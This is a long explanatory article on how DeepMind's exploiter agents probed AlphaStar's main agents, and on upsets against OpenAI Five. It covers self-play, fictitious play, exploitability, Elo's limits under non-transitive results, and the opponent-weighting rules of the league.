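# Exploiter agents and human upsets against AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

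## How self-play agents are trained, and how a weaker player can beat a stronger one

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are AI systems that reached the top level of human play in 2019, AlphaStar in the video game StarCraft II and OpenAI Five in Dota 2. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar, and OpenAI built OpenAI Five. Both systems improved through self-play, which means playing enormous numbers of games against versions of themselves, and both became stronger than nearly all the people who played against them.

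AlphaStar and OpenAI Five also lost some games, and some of the winners were by most measures weaker players. DeepMind trained "exploiter" agents solely to find weaknesses in AlphaStar's main agents. When OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, a few human teams beat it, and one won ten games in a row. Whether a player that is weaker overall can reliably defeat a stronger system trained by self-play depends a good deal on what "weaker" and "reliably" mean, and a little game theory helps define both.

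### The two games

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game from Blizzard Entertainment, usually played one-on-one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. Both players start with a small base and a few workers, then gather resources, construct buildings, raise armies and research technology, all in real time. A player who loses every building loses the game. Games last about ten minutes. Players can see enemy units only within sight of their own, so they have to scout and guess. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues put the number of possible choices at each step at roughly 10<sup>26</sup> in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, DeepMind's main account of AlphaStar.

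Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, is a game between two teams of five players, who each control one hero. The teams' bases sit in opposite corners of a square map, and a team wins by destroying a building called the ancient in the enemy's base. Heroes collect gold and spend it on items that make them more powerful. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI Five made some 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives 80 moves for a typical chess game and 150 for Go. Copies of one neural network controlled all five of OpenAI Five's heroes, so in game theory a match is still a contest between two sides.

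### Self-play and its cycles

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent starts out playing badly. After each batch of games, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network to make the choices that led to wins more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. The agent needs an opponent of about the right strength, because winning or losing every game gives it almost no information about what to change. In self-play, that opponent is a copy of the agent. The agent trains until it beats the copy, then a copy of the improved agent becomes the new opponent, and the process repeats. OpenAI Five trained in much the same way, with its newest policy playing itself in 80% of games and older versions in the other 20%.

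*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that this recipe assumes a new version that beats the last one also beats all the versions before it. This is false in rock-paper-scissors. If an agent always plays rock, training against its latest copy teaches it to play paper, then scissors, and then rock again, so three successful rounds return it to where it started. Game theorists call this pattern, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, non-transitivity.

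Few games are as bad as rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues proved that a symmetric game in which one side's gain is the other's loss splits into two parts. In the transitive part, the difference between two agents' ratings settles the result. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others. Most games mix the two, and cycles are common where players move at the same time or cannot see everything, as in poker and StarCraft. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws the line in much the same place: self-play provably converges in two-sided games without hidden information, but can oscillate in games like poker and leave policies that are easy to exploit. (A proof of convergence is a statement about the limit, of course. It guarantees nothing about a particular network whose makers stopped training it after a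 month or two.)

The classic remedy is fictitious play, which goes back to Brown in 1951. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mix of opponents. Plain self-play keeps computing a best response to the latest strategy, whereas fictitious play computes one to the average of all the strategies so far. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, suppose the first strategy is rock. The best response is paper. The average is then half rock and half paper, and the best response to that is paper again. After one rock and two papers, scissors is as good a response as paper, so suppose scissors is added next. Over these four steps, the most an opponent can expect to win per game against a random draw from the strategies so far falls from 1 to 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4. As more strategies are added, the mix approaches one third of each.

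Robinson proved in 1951 that the average converges in this way in two-player zero-sum games, but, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) notes, the number of steps can grow exponentially. Fictitious self-play, which Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver introduced in 2015, replaces the exact best response with reinforcement learning. In its common modern form, the agent trains against opponents drawn at random from saved, frozen copies of itself. This wastes many games on old versions that the agent already beats every time, so AlphaStar's designers weighted the draw towards opponents it still lost to.

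The guarantee applies only to the *average* player, meaning one who picks a saved version at random before each game. The newest version alone may be as easy to beat as a player who always throws rock. Berner and colleagues describe their training as similar in spirit to fictitious play, but they fielded OpenAI Five's latest policy rather than an average one, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

DeepMind's team measured the trade-off in a small-scale version of AlphaStar's training. Plain self-play produced an agent with an Elo rating of 1519, against 1143 for fictitious self-play, but it was also more prone to forgetting. Its worst win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training, was 46%, compared with about 70% for fictitious self-play.

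More recent work makes the case against plain self-play look weaker. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) trained agents 7,000 times on five hidden-information games small enough to calculate exactly how beatable each agent was. Methods built on fictitious play and its relatives did not outperform ordinary policy-gradient methods in self-play, including PPO, the algorithm used to train OpenAI Five. The ordinary methods needed careful tuning, in particular a stronger push than usual towards keeping the policy random, which plausibly reduces the cycling. These games are like tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, though, and far simpler than StarCraft, so the results may not carry over.

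### Exploitability

Write $u(\pi,\pi')$ for the average score of strategy $\pi$ against strategy $\pi'$. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game $u(\pi,\pi')=-u(\pi',\pi)$, and the exploitability of $\pi$ is what a best response would score against it:

$$\operatorname{expl}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\,u(\pi',\pi).$$

Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because paper wins every time. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an exploitability of 1/4, because paper is still the best reply but wins only half the games and loses a quarter to scissors. Playing each a third of the time has an exploitability of 0. If the two seats in a game differ, as when one side moves first, the usual definition averages the best response's score over both seats.

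A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. In these games, it is the same as zero exploitability. *Student of Games* (2021) describes an equilibrium strategy as perfect defence, meaning that on average it will not lose to anyone, even an opponent who knows it completely and plays the best possible reply. But it may not win much. Playing rock, paper and scissors one-third of the time each only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, although in more complex games an equilibrium player does benefit from an opponent's mistakes.

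The best response to a flawed strategy can be a terrible strategy in general. Always playing paper beats an opponent who always plays rock, but it loses to anyone who switches to scissors. An exploiter can therefore be good at beating its target without being a good player overall.

Researchers cannot compute an agent's exploitability in a game as large as StarCraft or Dota, but they can freeze the agent and train a new one solely to beat it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports such a test on Solly, an agent trained by self-play for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The trained opponents won about 1 unit per round against a very early version of Solly and about 0.25 against advanced versions. These figures are lower bounds on how much an opponent can win from Solly, since a better or longer search might find one that wins more.

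### What a rating can and cannot hold

A rating compresses a player's results into one number. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the predicted chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ depends only on the gap between their ratings:

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(r_i-r_j)/400}}.$$

In the Elo system, the winner of each game takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. Blizzard's MMR and the TrueSkill ratings OpenAI used work similarly but on different scales. An 80% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 240 points in Elo, about 480 in MMR, and 8.3 in OpenAI's version of TrueSkill.

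In a hypothetical group of five players, M is a strong main agent that beats each of A, B and C 90% of the time. E is an exploiter that beats each of them only 20% of the time but beats M 70% of the time. A, B and C are even with one another, and everyone plays everyone else equally often.

| | Win rate against M | Against E | Against A, B or C | Average | Best-fitting Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
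| M | – | 30% | 90% | 75% | +170 |
| A, B and C (each) | 10% | 80% | 50% | 47.5% | 0 |
| E | 70% | – | 20% | 32.5% | −90 |

E is the worst player in the group by a clear margin but is favored to beat M.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, and the Elo column is based on this result. The predictions for individual pairings can still be wrong. M is rated about 260 points above E, so the formula predicts that M beats E 82% of the time, but the true figure is 30%.

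No other choice of numbers would do better on all the pairings at once. M beats A at odds of 9 to 1, and A beats E at odds of 4 to 1. Elo odds multiply along a chain, so any ratings that got those two right would have to make M a 36-to-1 favourite over E, about 97%. In general, as the same paper proves, ratings can reproduce a set of win rates only if the log-odds round every triangle of players sum to zero. Here they give

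$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1}+\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}+\log\frac{0.7}{0.3}=\log 84\approx 4.4.$$

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proved that once results are non-transitive in this sense, the final ratings depend on who plays whom. Even the order of the ratings can change. If M and E each play only A, M ends up about 620 points ahead of E. If E plays only M, E ends up about 150 points ahead of M, although no player's skill has changed. Adding copies of a player to the pool has a similar effect. With ten identical copies of M in the group, E's average overtakes M's.

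In such a group, the equilibrium mix replaces "the best player". Someone who had to choose one of the five before each game, against a rival doing the same, should pick M a third of the time, one of A, B and C two ninths of the time, and E four ninths of the time, the most of any player, even though E has the worst average.

Real programs can beat one another in a cycle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues compared two stripped-down versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with an older program called Zen. The version with a value network beat the version with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy-network version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

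*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) gives a reason to expect few such upsets against a very strong player. It hypothesizes that cycles are common among middling strategies and become rarer towards the top, where skill matters far more than style. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found this pattern in human games from the site Lichess, with most cycles at middle ratings and fewer at high ones. Some contests have hardly any cycles. In *Game Arena* (2026), language models playing the deception game Werewolf fell into a strict order over 31,472 games, so one rating per model was enough to rank them. Random samples of 1,000 of those games still contained about two cycles on average, so cycles that appear in a short series may be due to chance.

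But all of this evidence comes from players that someone happened to match against each other. Without E in the table, M would look flawless. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues similarly point out that an agent that appears to be dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. Someone who had only ever seen rock play paper would dismiss rock and think paper unbeatable. The best known player may also be far from the best possible one.

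### "Weaker" and "reliably"

From here on, "weaker overall" means having a lower rating or a lower average win rate against the whole field. E is weaker than M in this sense.

People also call a challenger weak when it has fewer resources, such as less computing power or training time, but such a challenger can be the stronger player. After OpenAI Five had finished its public games, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and code. Rerun used about a fifth of the computing power and beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. Because Rerun was much stronger, its wins were not upsets. When an exploiter trained with few resources wins, the result is evidence of a particular weakness in its target only if the exploiter also plays poorly against other opponents.

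A player may also be narrow, relying on one good trick. Such a player usually has a low rating too, but only if the field includes opponents who can counter the trick. A strong system may likewise have weaknesses that its opponents have not exposed. Berner and colleagues acknowledged that beating the world champions in a single match showed great skill but did not prove that OpenAI Five could handle everything human players might try. They opened it to the public partly to find out whether it could.

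"Reliably" can mean a high win rate against one fixed opponent. A frozen player keeps making the same kinds of mistakes, so a trick that works 70% of the time will continue to work at that rate. Even so, a player with a 70% win rate has only about a 3% chance of winning ten games in a row.

Beating an opponent that can adapt is much harder. A human who loses twice to the same ambush starts looking for it, and a learning agent that trains against E may stop losing to E, though it may get worse against other opponents in the process. The weaker player would be reliable in this stronger sense only if the opponent tried to close the gap and failed. DeepMind's official test of AlphaStar on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service, could not settle either version of the question. AlphaStar played there under anonymous accounts against whatever opponents the service assigned, and Vinyals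 and colleagues acknowledge that this did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play.

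## How AlphaStar's exploiter agents were trained

AlphaStar trained for 44 days in what DeepMind called the league, a growing pool of agents that played one another. Three of the learners were main agents, which had to become strong against every opponent and later played on Battle.net. The other nine were exploiters, which spent most of their training playing other agents repeatedly to find weaknesses. Human players on Battle.net could not do this, because they could not seek out AlphaStar and play it hundreds of times. Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

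DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (October 2019) compares exploiters to a StarCraft player's practice partners, who are useful for exposing a friend's flaws whether or not they can beat anyone else. DeepMind had found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. The post attributes this to some strategies being easier to improve than others. Suppose a Protoss agent can build its army around Void Rays, Stalkers or Immortals, and Stalkers are the easiest to use well. Reinforcement learning then pushes the agent towards Stalkers, and it stops using Void Rays before it has learned to handle them. None of its past versions attacks well with Void Rays, so it never learns to stop such an attack. A main exploiter is rewarded for beating the main agent by any means, which gives it an incentive to learn to use Void Rays well.

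In the earlier version of AlphaStar, unveiled in January 2019, each agent had its own goal, according to DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019). One agent might have to beat a single competitor, while another might have to beat several and build more of a particular unit. DeepMind drew the final players from the league's Nash equilibrium mix, so that version's strength came partly from the variety of its agents. The later version replaced the individual goals with fixed roles, and its single main agent for each race had to play well on its own.

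### Starting from human games

All twelve learners began as copies of networks trained to imitate human players. Vinyals and colleagues trained one network per race to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. They then trained the networks further on 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200 MMR. On Battle.net these networks averaged 3,699 MMR, better than 84% of ranked players.

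Each network also received a summary of the human's strategy, consisting of the first 20 units and buildings plus a tally of everything the player made during the game. This let one network learn many openings. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind could give a main agent the summary of a randomly chosen human game and reward it for playing similarly.

The agents had to start from human data because many StarCraft strategies are useless until they are complete. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a master's thesis by one of the system's designers, gives the example of the Banshee, a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible. To punish an opponent with weak air defences, a player has to scout, put up a series of buildings, produce the Banshee, research its cloak, and then fly it in and out at the right moments. Trying this with any step missing is worse than not trying it, so an agent that learns purely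 by trial and error learns to avoid the strategy long before it gets every step right. In small-scale tests, an agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, while an agent that used human data in every way DeepMind had devised reached 1,540.

Throughout training, every agent was penalized when its choices drifted from those of the imitation network, which kept the league exploring the kinds of play that humans use. This suited a system that was going to face humans, but it probably also narrowed the exploiters' search. They might have missed a weakness that only a strategy very unlike human play could expose.

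### Twelve learners and almost 900 frozen players

Each learner periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which could serve as an opponent but no longer learned. The league had created almost 900 players by the end. A central program, the coordinator, estimated how often each agent beat each of the others and used these estimates to assign opponents. Extra games played only for measurement kept the estimates up to date.

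The three kinds of learner used the same network design and learning algorithm. According to Vinyals and colleagues, they differed only in which opponents they played, when they saved a copy, and how likely they were to start over from the imitation network.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 (one per race) | 3 (one per race) | 6 (two per race) |
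| Opponents | Current main agents and frozen players | Current main agents, or their older versions | All frozen players |
| Saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Starts over | Never | After every save | After a save, with 25% probability |

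A step is one decision by the agent. DeepMind reported that each learner processed about 50,000 steps per second, so 2 billion steps take about 11 hours and 4 billion take about 22.

A main agent played 35% of its games as self-play against the current main agents of all three races. It played another 50% against frozen players from the whole league, picked by prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which favours opponents that the agent has trouble beating. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and against older main agents that it could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, these games were also self-play.

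DI-engine, an open-source toolkit that re-creates the league, includes one version of this check in *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*. The program checks for old exploits before it checks for ordinary forgetting. It first looks for any past main exploiter that beats the main agent more than 70% of the time. If it finds one, it draws the next opponent from among the past main exploiters. Otherwise, it picks one of the main agents and looks for older versions that the learner now beats less than 70% of the time.

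In training, a main agent plays only frozen copies of exploiters, and an exploiter can take most of a day to save one. Until then, the exploiter practises against an opponent that keeps changing, but not in response to the exploiter. An exploiter's wins in training therefore don't show that it could beat an opponent adapting to it.

### How PFSP picks an opponent

Suppose that learner $A$ needs an opponent from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of frozen players. PFSP picks player $B$ with probability

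$$\frac{f\big(P[A\text{ beats }B]\big)}{\sum_{C\in\mathcal{C}} f\big(P[A\text{ beats }C]\big)},$$

where $f$ is a function that turns the learner's win rate into a weight. DeepMind used two main choices of $f$:

$$f_{\text{hard}}(x)=(1-x)^p,\qquad f_{\text{var}}(x)=x(1-x).$$

The "hard" weighting gives the most games to the opponents that beat the learner most often, and none at all to an opponent that always loses. A larger exponent $p$ concentrates the games more heavily on the toughest opponents. The "variance" weighting is largest at a win rate of 50% and falls to zero at both ends, so it favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. (It takes its name from the variance of a single win-or-lose result, which is also $x(1-x)$.)

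For example, suppose a league has three frozen players, which the learner beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. With an exponent of 2, the hard weights are $0.1^2=0.01$, $0.5^2=0.25$ and $0.8^2=0.64$. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.90, gives that player's share of the games. The variance weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50.

| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Share of games, uniform | Share, hard weighting | Share, variance weighting |
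|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The learner wins 29% of its games with the hard weighting, 48% with the variance weighting, and 53% with uniform sampling. A main agent could therefore be getting stronger while losing most of its PFSP games.

Vinyals and colleagues do not specify the exponent in their description of the method. *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents a scaled-down copy of the system, built from DeepMind's published pseudocode. The copy's main agents use a squared weighting, as DI-engine's do. An exponent of 1 would spread the games more evenly, giving the three opponents 7%, 36% and 57% of them.

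The choice of weighting matters most when a single exploiter has found a new strategy. If a main agent drew its opponents uniformly from 900 frozen players, it would face that exploiter in only one game in 900. It would also gain little from learning to counter the strategy. Raising its win rate against the exploiter from 20% to 70% would raise its average over the whole league by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and it might easily lose more than that against other opponents while it adjusted.

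Suppose the main agent beats each of the other 899 players 90% of the time and the exploiter only 20% of the time. Under the squared hard weighting, the 899 players have a combined weight of $899\times0.01=8.99$, and the exploiter alone has 0.64. The exploiter's share of PFSP games is then $0.64/9.63$, or about 7%, some 60 times its share under uniform sampling. If the main agent beats the others 99% of the time, the exploiter's share rises to 88%. The share grows as the main agent improves against the other players and shrinks as it learns to beat the exploiter.

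Vinyals and colleagues describe the hard weighting as a smooth approximation to maximizing the agent's worst result against anyone in the league, whereas uniform sampling maximizes its average result. The worst result is the better target for an agent that should be hard to exploit. But the weighting only covers players already in the league, so the method depends on the exploiters to keep finding new weaknesses.

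The hard weighting gives the largest possible weight to an opponent that wins every game, even though the learner gains almost nothing from losing to it. DeepMind therefore switched to the variance weighting for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling. In DI-engine's version, if a main agent is due to play another main agent that beats it more than 70% of the time, it instead plays an older version of that opponent, chosen using the variance weighting.

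### One run of a main exploiter

A main exploiter begins each run as the imitation network, which plays at roughly the level of a good amateur. It trains to beat the current main agents, which by the end of training had reached Grandmaster level, the highest division on Battle.net. At first it loses nearly every game, so it has very little to learn from.

The remedy was a curriculum based on the exploiter's chance of beating the current main agent. While that chance was below 20%, the exploiter played half of its games against older, frozen versions of the main agents, chosen by the variance weighting. Once it passed 20%, it played only the current ones. Liu and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which the main exploiter plays only older versions until it wins more than 10% of its games against the current main agent.

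The variance weighting automatically shifts the exploiter's games toward stronger opponents as it improves. Suppose a main agent has three saved versions, from early, midway and late in training, and a new exploiter beats them 50%, 10% and 1% of the time. The versions then get 71%, 26% and 3% of the curriculum games. After some training, the exploiter's win rates might be 90%, 50% and 10%, which would change the shares to 21%, 58% and 21%. The squared hard weighting would have given the largest share of the new exploiter's games, 48%, to the late version, which it almost never beats.

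Older versions of the main agent are useful training opponents because they probably share some of its tendencies. A strategy that beats an earlier version therefore has a fair chance of beating the current one, perhaps with some refinement. An unrelated weak opponent would be just as easy to beat, but the exploiter would learn less about the main agent from it.

Training ends when a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps. Each exploiter plays one race but faces main agents of all three, so a trick that works only against Zerg isn't enough to end the run early. Because of the step limit, a main exploiter may be frozen without having beaten any of the main agents.

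The size of the league gives a rough idea of how often exploiters ran out of time. Vinyals and colleagues mention that the main agent's copy number 40 appeared on day 20, or one copy every 12 hours. If every exploiter had run to its limit at this pace, 44 days would have produced about 920 players, slightly more than the actual total. So exploiters in general can't have reached the 70% mark early very often. This is weaker evidence about main exploiters, because they would account for only about a seventh of the 920, and a moderate number of early successes among them would barely change the total.

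After saving a frozen copy of itself, the main exploiter always resets to the imitation network and starts training again. DeepMind reset exploiters to encourage diversity. An exploiter that continued training without a reset would probably keep refining its old trick. The main agents can still practise against that trick by playing the frozen copy, while the reset exploiter looks for another. If the main agents still haven't learned to counter the old trick by then, the new run may arrive at it again, which adds a second copy of the trick to the league and increases its share of the main agents' games.

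### League exploiters

League exploiters faced a broader range of opponents than main exploiters did. They played frozen copies of main agents, main exploiters and other league exploiters, selected by prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP). According to Vinyals and colleagues, league exploiters were meant to find blind spots of the whole league, meaning strategies that no player in it can beat.

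To save a copy early, a league exploiter had to beat every player in the league in more than 70% of games, and by the last weeks the league had hundreds of players. A single old specialist that countered its strategy was enough to prevent an early save, so most league exploiters probably saved their copies at the time limit of 2 billion steps, or roughly twice a day.

After each save, a league exploiter had a 25% chance of being reset to the imitation network. On average, it trained through four saves, or about two days, before starting over, but about one run in 18 would last through ten saves without a reset. The league therefore had a mix of newly reset and more practised players, whereas each main exploiter had at most a day to find a weakness.

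The two reimplementations differ in how league exploiters pick their opponents. Liu and colleagues use a weighting they call "linear capped", which presumably limits how much extra attention the hardest opponents receive. DI-engine squares the loss rate, as it does for main agents. Vinyals and colleagues name the hard weighting as the default and give no separate rule for league exploiters.

### Why an exploiter can be easy to beat

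Vinyals and colleagues warn that exploiters may quickly find specialist strategies that are "not necessarily robust against exploitation". This is because a main exploiter plays only main agents and their older versions, so it isn't penalised for weaknesses that those opponents don't exploit. If the main agents tend to invest too little in early defence, for instance, the exploiter can learn to put everything into one early attack. The attack usually succeeds against these opponents, so the exploiter doesn't need to learn what to do when it fails. A player who sees the attack coming and holds it off may then win easily.

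According to DeepMind, agents in the earlier league favoured risky rushes in the first days of training, such as building Photon Cannons (armed towers) very quickly. As training went on and the opposition improved, they dropped these for other strategies, such as building a stronger economy with extra workers.

League exploiters play a wider range of opponents, so their strategies have to work against more kinds of play. But no main exploiter trains against them, so a league exploiter can develop a strategy that beats all the frozen players yet has an obvious weakness that none of them happens to attack. Once a copy of the exploiter joins the league, main agents and other league exploiters can look for the weakness, but the frozen copy can't fix it.

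Short runs make the fragility worse. A main agent has 44 days in which to patch its weaknesses, while a main exploiter goes back to the beginning after every save. DeepMind could accept this because it never meant to field the exploiters. A frozen exploiter had done its job if the main agents learned to beat it, even if it lost to everyone else as well. (Later designers made other choices. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, for instance, added exploiters that continue training old ones.)

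Fragility could also make an exploiter weaker overall. The training rules allow such an exploiter but don't guarantee one, because a main exploiter that beat all three main agents through all-round skill would meet the same 70% condition as one with a single good trick.

### The hardware behind the exploiters

DeepMind gave each of the twelve learners, exploiters included, 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, which are processors built for neural networks, and enough ordinary computing power to run 16,000 games at once. Half of the TPUs computed the actions in those games and half updated the network. Han and colleagues put the whole league at 3,072 TPU cores and 192,000 simultaneous games. Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters, so they used three quarters of this, or 2,304 cores and 144,000 games. The three agents that DeepMind wanted to field used the remaining quarter.

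A main exploiter trained for at most 4 billion steps before starting over, about 2% of the steps a main agent completed in 44 days. However, it used computing power at the same rate as the main agent it targeted, and it started with a fair knowledge of human play.

But even 2% was a lot of practice. The learning algorithm used each piece of recorded play twice, so a full run covered at least 2 billion different decisions. AlphaStar made a decision about every 370 milliseconds on average, so this was more than 20 years of game time, or over a million ten-minute games, nearly all against the main agents or their earlier versions. A win by a main exploiter therefore proves that the main agent had a weakness, and that a day on 32 TPUs with unlimited access to the target was enough to find it. It is much weaker evidence that a person could find the same weakness in a handful of games.

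## How often the exploiters beat AlphaStar's main agents

Each main exploiter was frozen when it either reached a 70% win rate or ran out of time. Vinyals and colleagues do not say how many runs ended each way, so their paper gives no success rate for exploiters. It does report a very large tournament among the frozen players and smaller experiments in which DeepMind trained leagues with and without exploiters.

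The analysis of the league used about 130 million games. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), who later re-analysed the table of results in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, report that it has 888 players. That makes about 394,000 pairings, or about 330 games per pairing if DeepMind spread the games evenly. Two equally good players would almost never produce a 70% win rate over that many games, so lopsided results in this table are not due to chance.

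### Main agents rose and main exploiters fell

The main agents of all three races improved steadily over the 44 days, but later main exploiters performed worse than earlier ones. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Exploiters also weakened over time in a later reimplementation of the league.

The decline in the main exploiters' ratings is only indirect evidence that they beat the main agents less often, because DeepMind rated each player on its games against the entire league. A main exploiter from day 40 might have needed a much narrower trick than one from day 10. It could then beat the main agents of day 40 and still have the lower rating, because the trick failed against everyone else. Alternatively, it may have run out of training time, since its step limit stayed the same while the main agents kept improving. In both cases the main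 agents had become harder to exploit with a day's training, but the exploiters had stopped beating them only in the second.

DeepMind also published a colour-coded chart of the results for Protoss against Protoss. According to the caption, the more recent main agents "win consistently against older main agents and exploiters". It is unclear whether "older" also applies to the exploiters. If it does, the main agents were beating exploiters they had already had time to practise against, and a new exploiter might still have beaten the main agent it trained against.

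### Three million cycles

Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles across the full table, with all three races. They included a cycle only if each of its three agents beat the next in at least 70% of their games. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone.

The ratio of 15,000 to 1 overstates the difference because most groups of three include an exploiter. At one copy each every 12 hours, the three main agents would have left about 260 frozen copies in total, and this number can be used to roughly correct the ratio.

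| Group of three | Possible groups | Cycles | Share that are cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | about 3 million | about 200 | 1 in 15,000 |
| At least one exploiter | about 113 million | about 3,000,000 | 1 in 38 |

Cycles were therefore about 400 times as common in groups with an exploiter, but they were still uncommon there. If a coin toss decided who dominated each pairing, one group in four would form a cycle.

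The cycles prove that some lower-rated players in the league reliably beat higher-rated ones. Every cycle includes at least one such upset, because if the higher-rated player always won, the ratings would fall at each step and could never return to the starting value. One pairing can belong to at most 886 groups of three players, so 3,000,000 cycles require at least about 3,400 different upsets. This means the lower-rated player won 70% or more of the games in a minimum of just under 1% of all pairings.

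The true number could be much higher, because upsets can happen without cycles. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, show that Elo can rank players in the wrong order even when there are no cycles. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 55% of the time, while Y beats Z 95% of the time. X is the favourite against both, but Y wins more games overall, so Elo rates Y higher. X's narrow edge over Y then looks like an upset, although X has no special trick against Y.

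Narrow agents often beat stronger ones in the league, but the cycle totals don't show how many of the losers were main agents. A cycle of three exploiters counts the same as one in which an exploiter beats a new main agent, and Vinyals and colleagues describe the interactions between exploiters as highly non-transitive. Some cycles may also come from differences between the races, since a Protoss player can be good against Terran and bad against Zerg.

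### What exploiters added to the league

If exploiters found real weaknesses, main agents that trained with them should have improved. DeepMind tested this by training three leagues: one with only main agents, one that added main exploiters, and one that added both main and league exploiters.

These leagues were much smaller than the full league. The agents played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, Kairos Junction, and training stopped after 10 billion steps. A main agent in the full league would have taken a little over two days to complete that many steps, which is about 5% of its 44-day total. Ten billion steps is also only two and a half times the limit for a single main-exploiter run, so if DeepMind kept that limit, a main exploiter could have completed as few as two runs.

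| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative Population Performance of the whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Each Elo rating came from 11,000 games. The total gain of 284 points would mean an 84% win rate in chess, but Vinyals and colleagues use a formula with *e* in place of 10, which gives only 67%. They also print an approximate formula, which gives 76%. Even 67% is a substantial improvement from changing only the composition of the league.

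The choice of opponents in this test may have favoured the league with league exploiters, because its main agents had already practised against opponents of that kind. The opponents included 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full league, and a set of agents trained to follow particular strategies. Larger leagues also train more agents at once, and Vinyals and colleagues do not report whether using the extra computing power to train the main agents would have helped as much.

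### Relative Population Performance

Relative Population Performance compares two whole leagues. Imagine that each league has a manager who must choose one player before each game without knowing the other's choice. Both managers know every player's win rate against every player in the other league, and each chooses at random with the best possible probabilities. If $P$ is the table of win rates for league $A$'s players against league $B$'s, and $p$ and $q$ are the two managers' equilibrium mixes, then

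$$\operatorname{RPP}(A,B)=p^{\top}P\,q,$$

which is the share of games that league $A$ wins. A value of 50% means that the leagues are equally strong.

For example, suppose league $B$ has players X, Y and Z, and league $A$ starts with only a main agent and then adds an exploiter.

| League A's player | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 80% | 80% | 10% | 57% |
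| Exploiter | 20% | 20% | 70% | 37% |

With only the main agent, league $A$ scores 10%, because the other manager always chooses Z. Once the exploiter joins, $A$'s manager should choose the exploiter seven times out of twelve and the main agent the other five. League $A$ then wins 45% of its games whichever player the other manager picks. The league does better although the main agent has not improved and the exploiter is worse on average.

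This makes the rise from 6% to 62% hard to interpret. Some of it presumably came from better main agents, as the Elo ratings suggest. But the larger leagues could also use their exploiters as players, which alone would tend to raise the score. AlphaStar's main agents played on Battle.net without exploiters, so the Elo column is a better guide to how much exploiters improved the system that people faced.

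Vinyals and colleagues present Relative Population Performance as a measure of exploitability, but it covers only the weaknesses that players in the opposing league can attack. They do not name the opposing league for these three figures.

### Seventeen strategies kept out of training

A main agent might learn to beat the exploiters in its own league but still lose to unfamiliar opponents. To check for this, DeepMind trained a separate set of agents to follow 17 hand-picked strategies, such as a cannon rush or early flying units. These agents trained without exploiters and never joined the league.

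DeepMind then counted how many of the 17 strategies the main agents could beat, meaning that they won more than 80 of 160 games. The share rose steadily during training. (The caption of the published chart has this backwards and describes the share of held-out agents that beat the main agents, but the chart's axis and the main text agree that the main agents were improving.)

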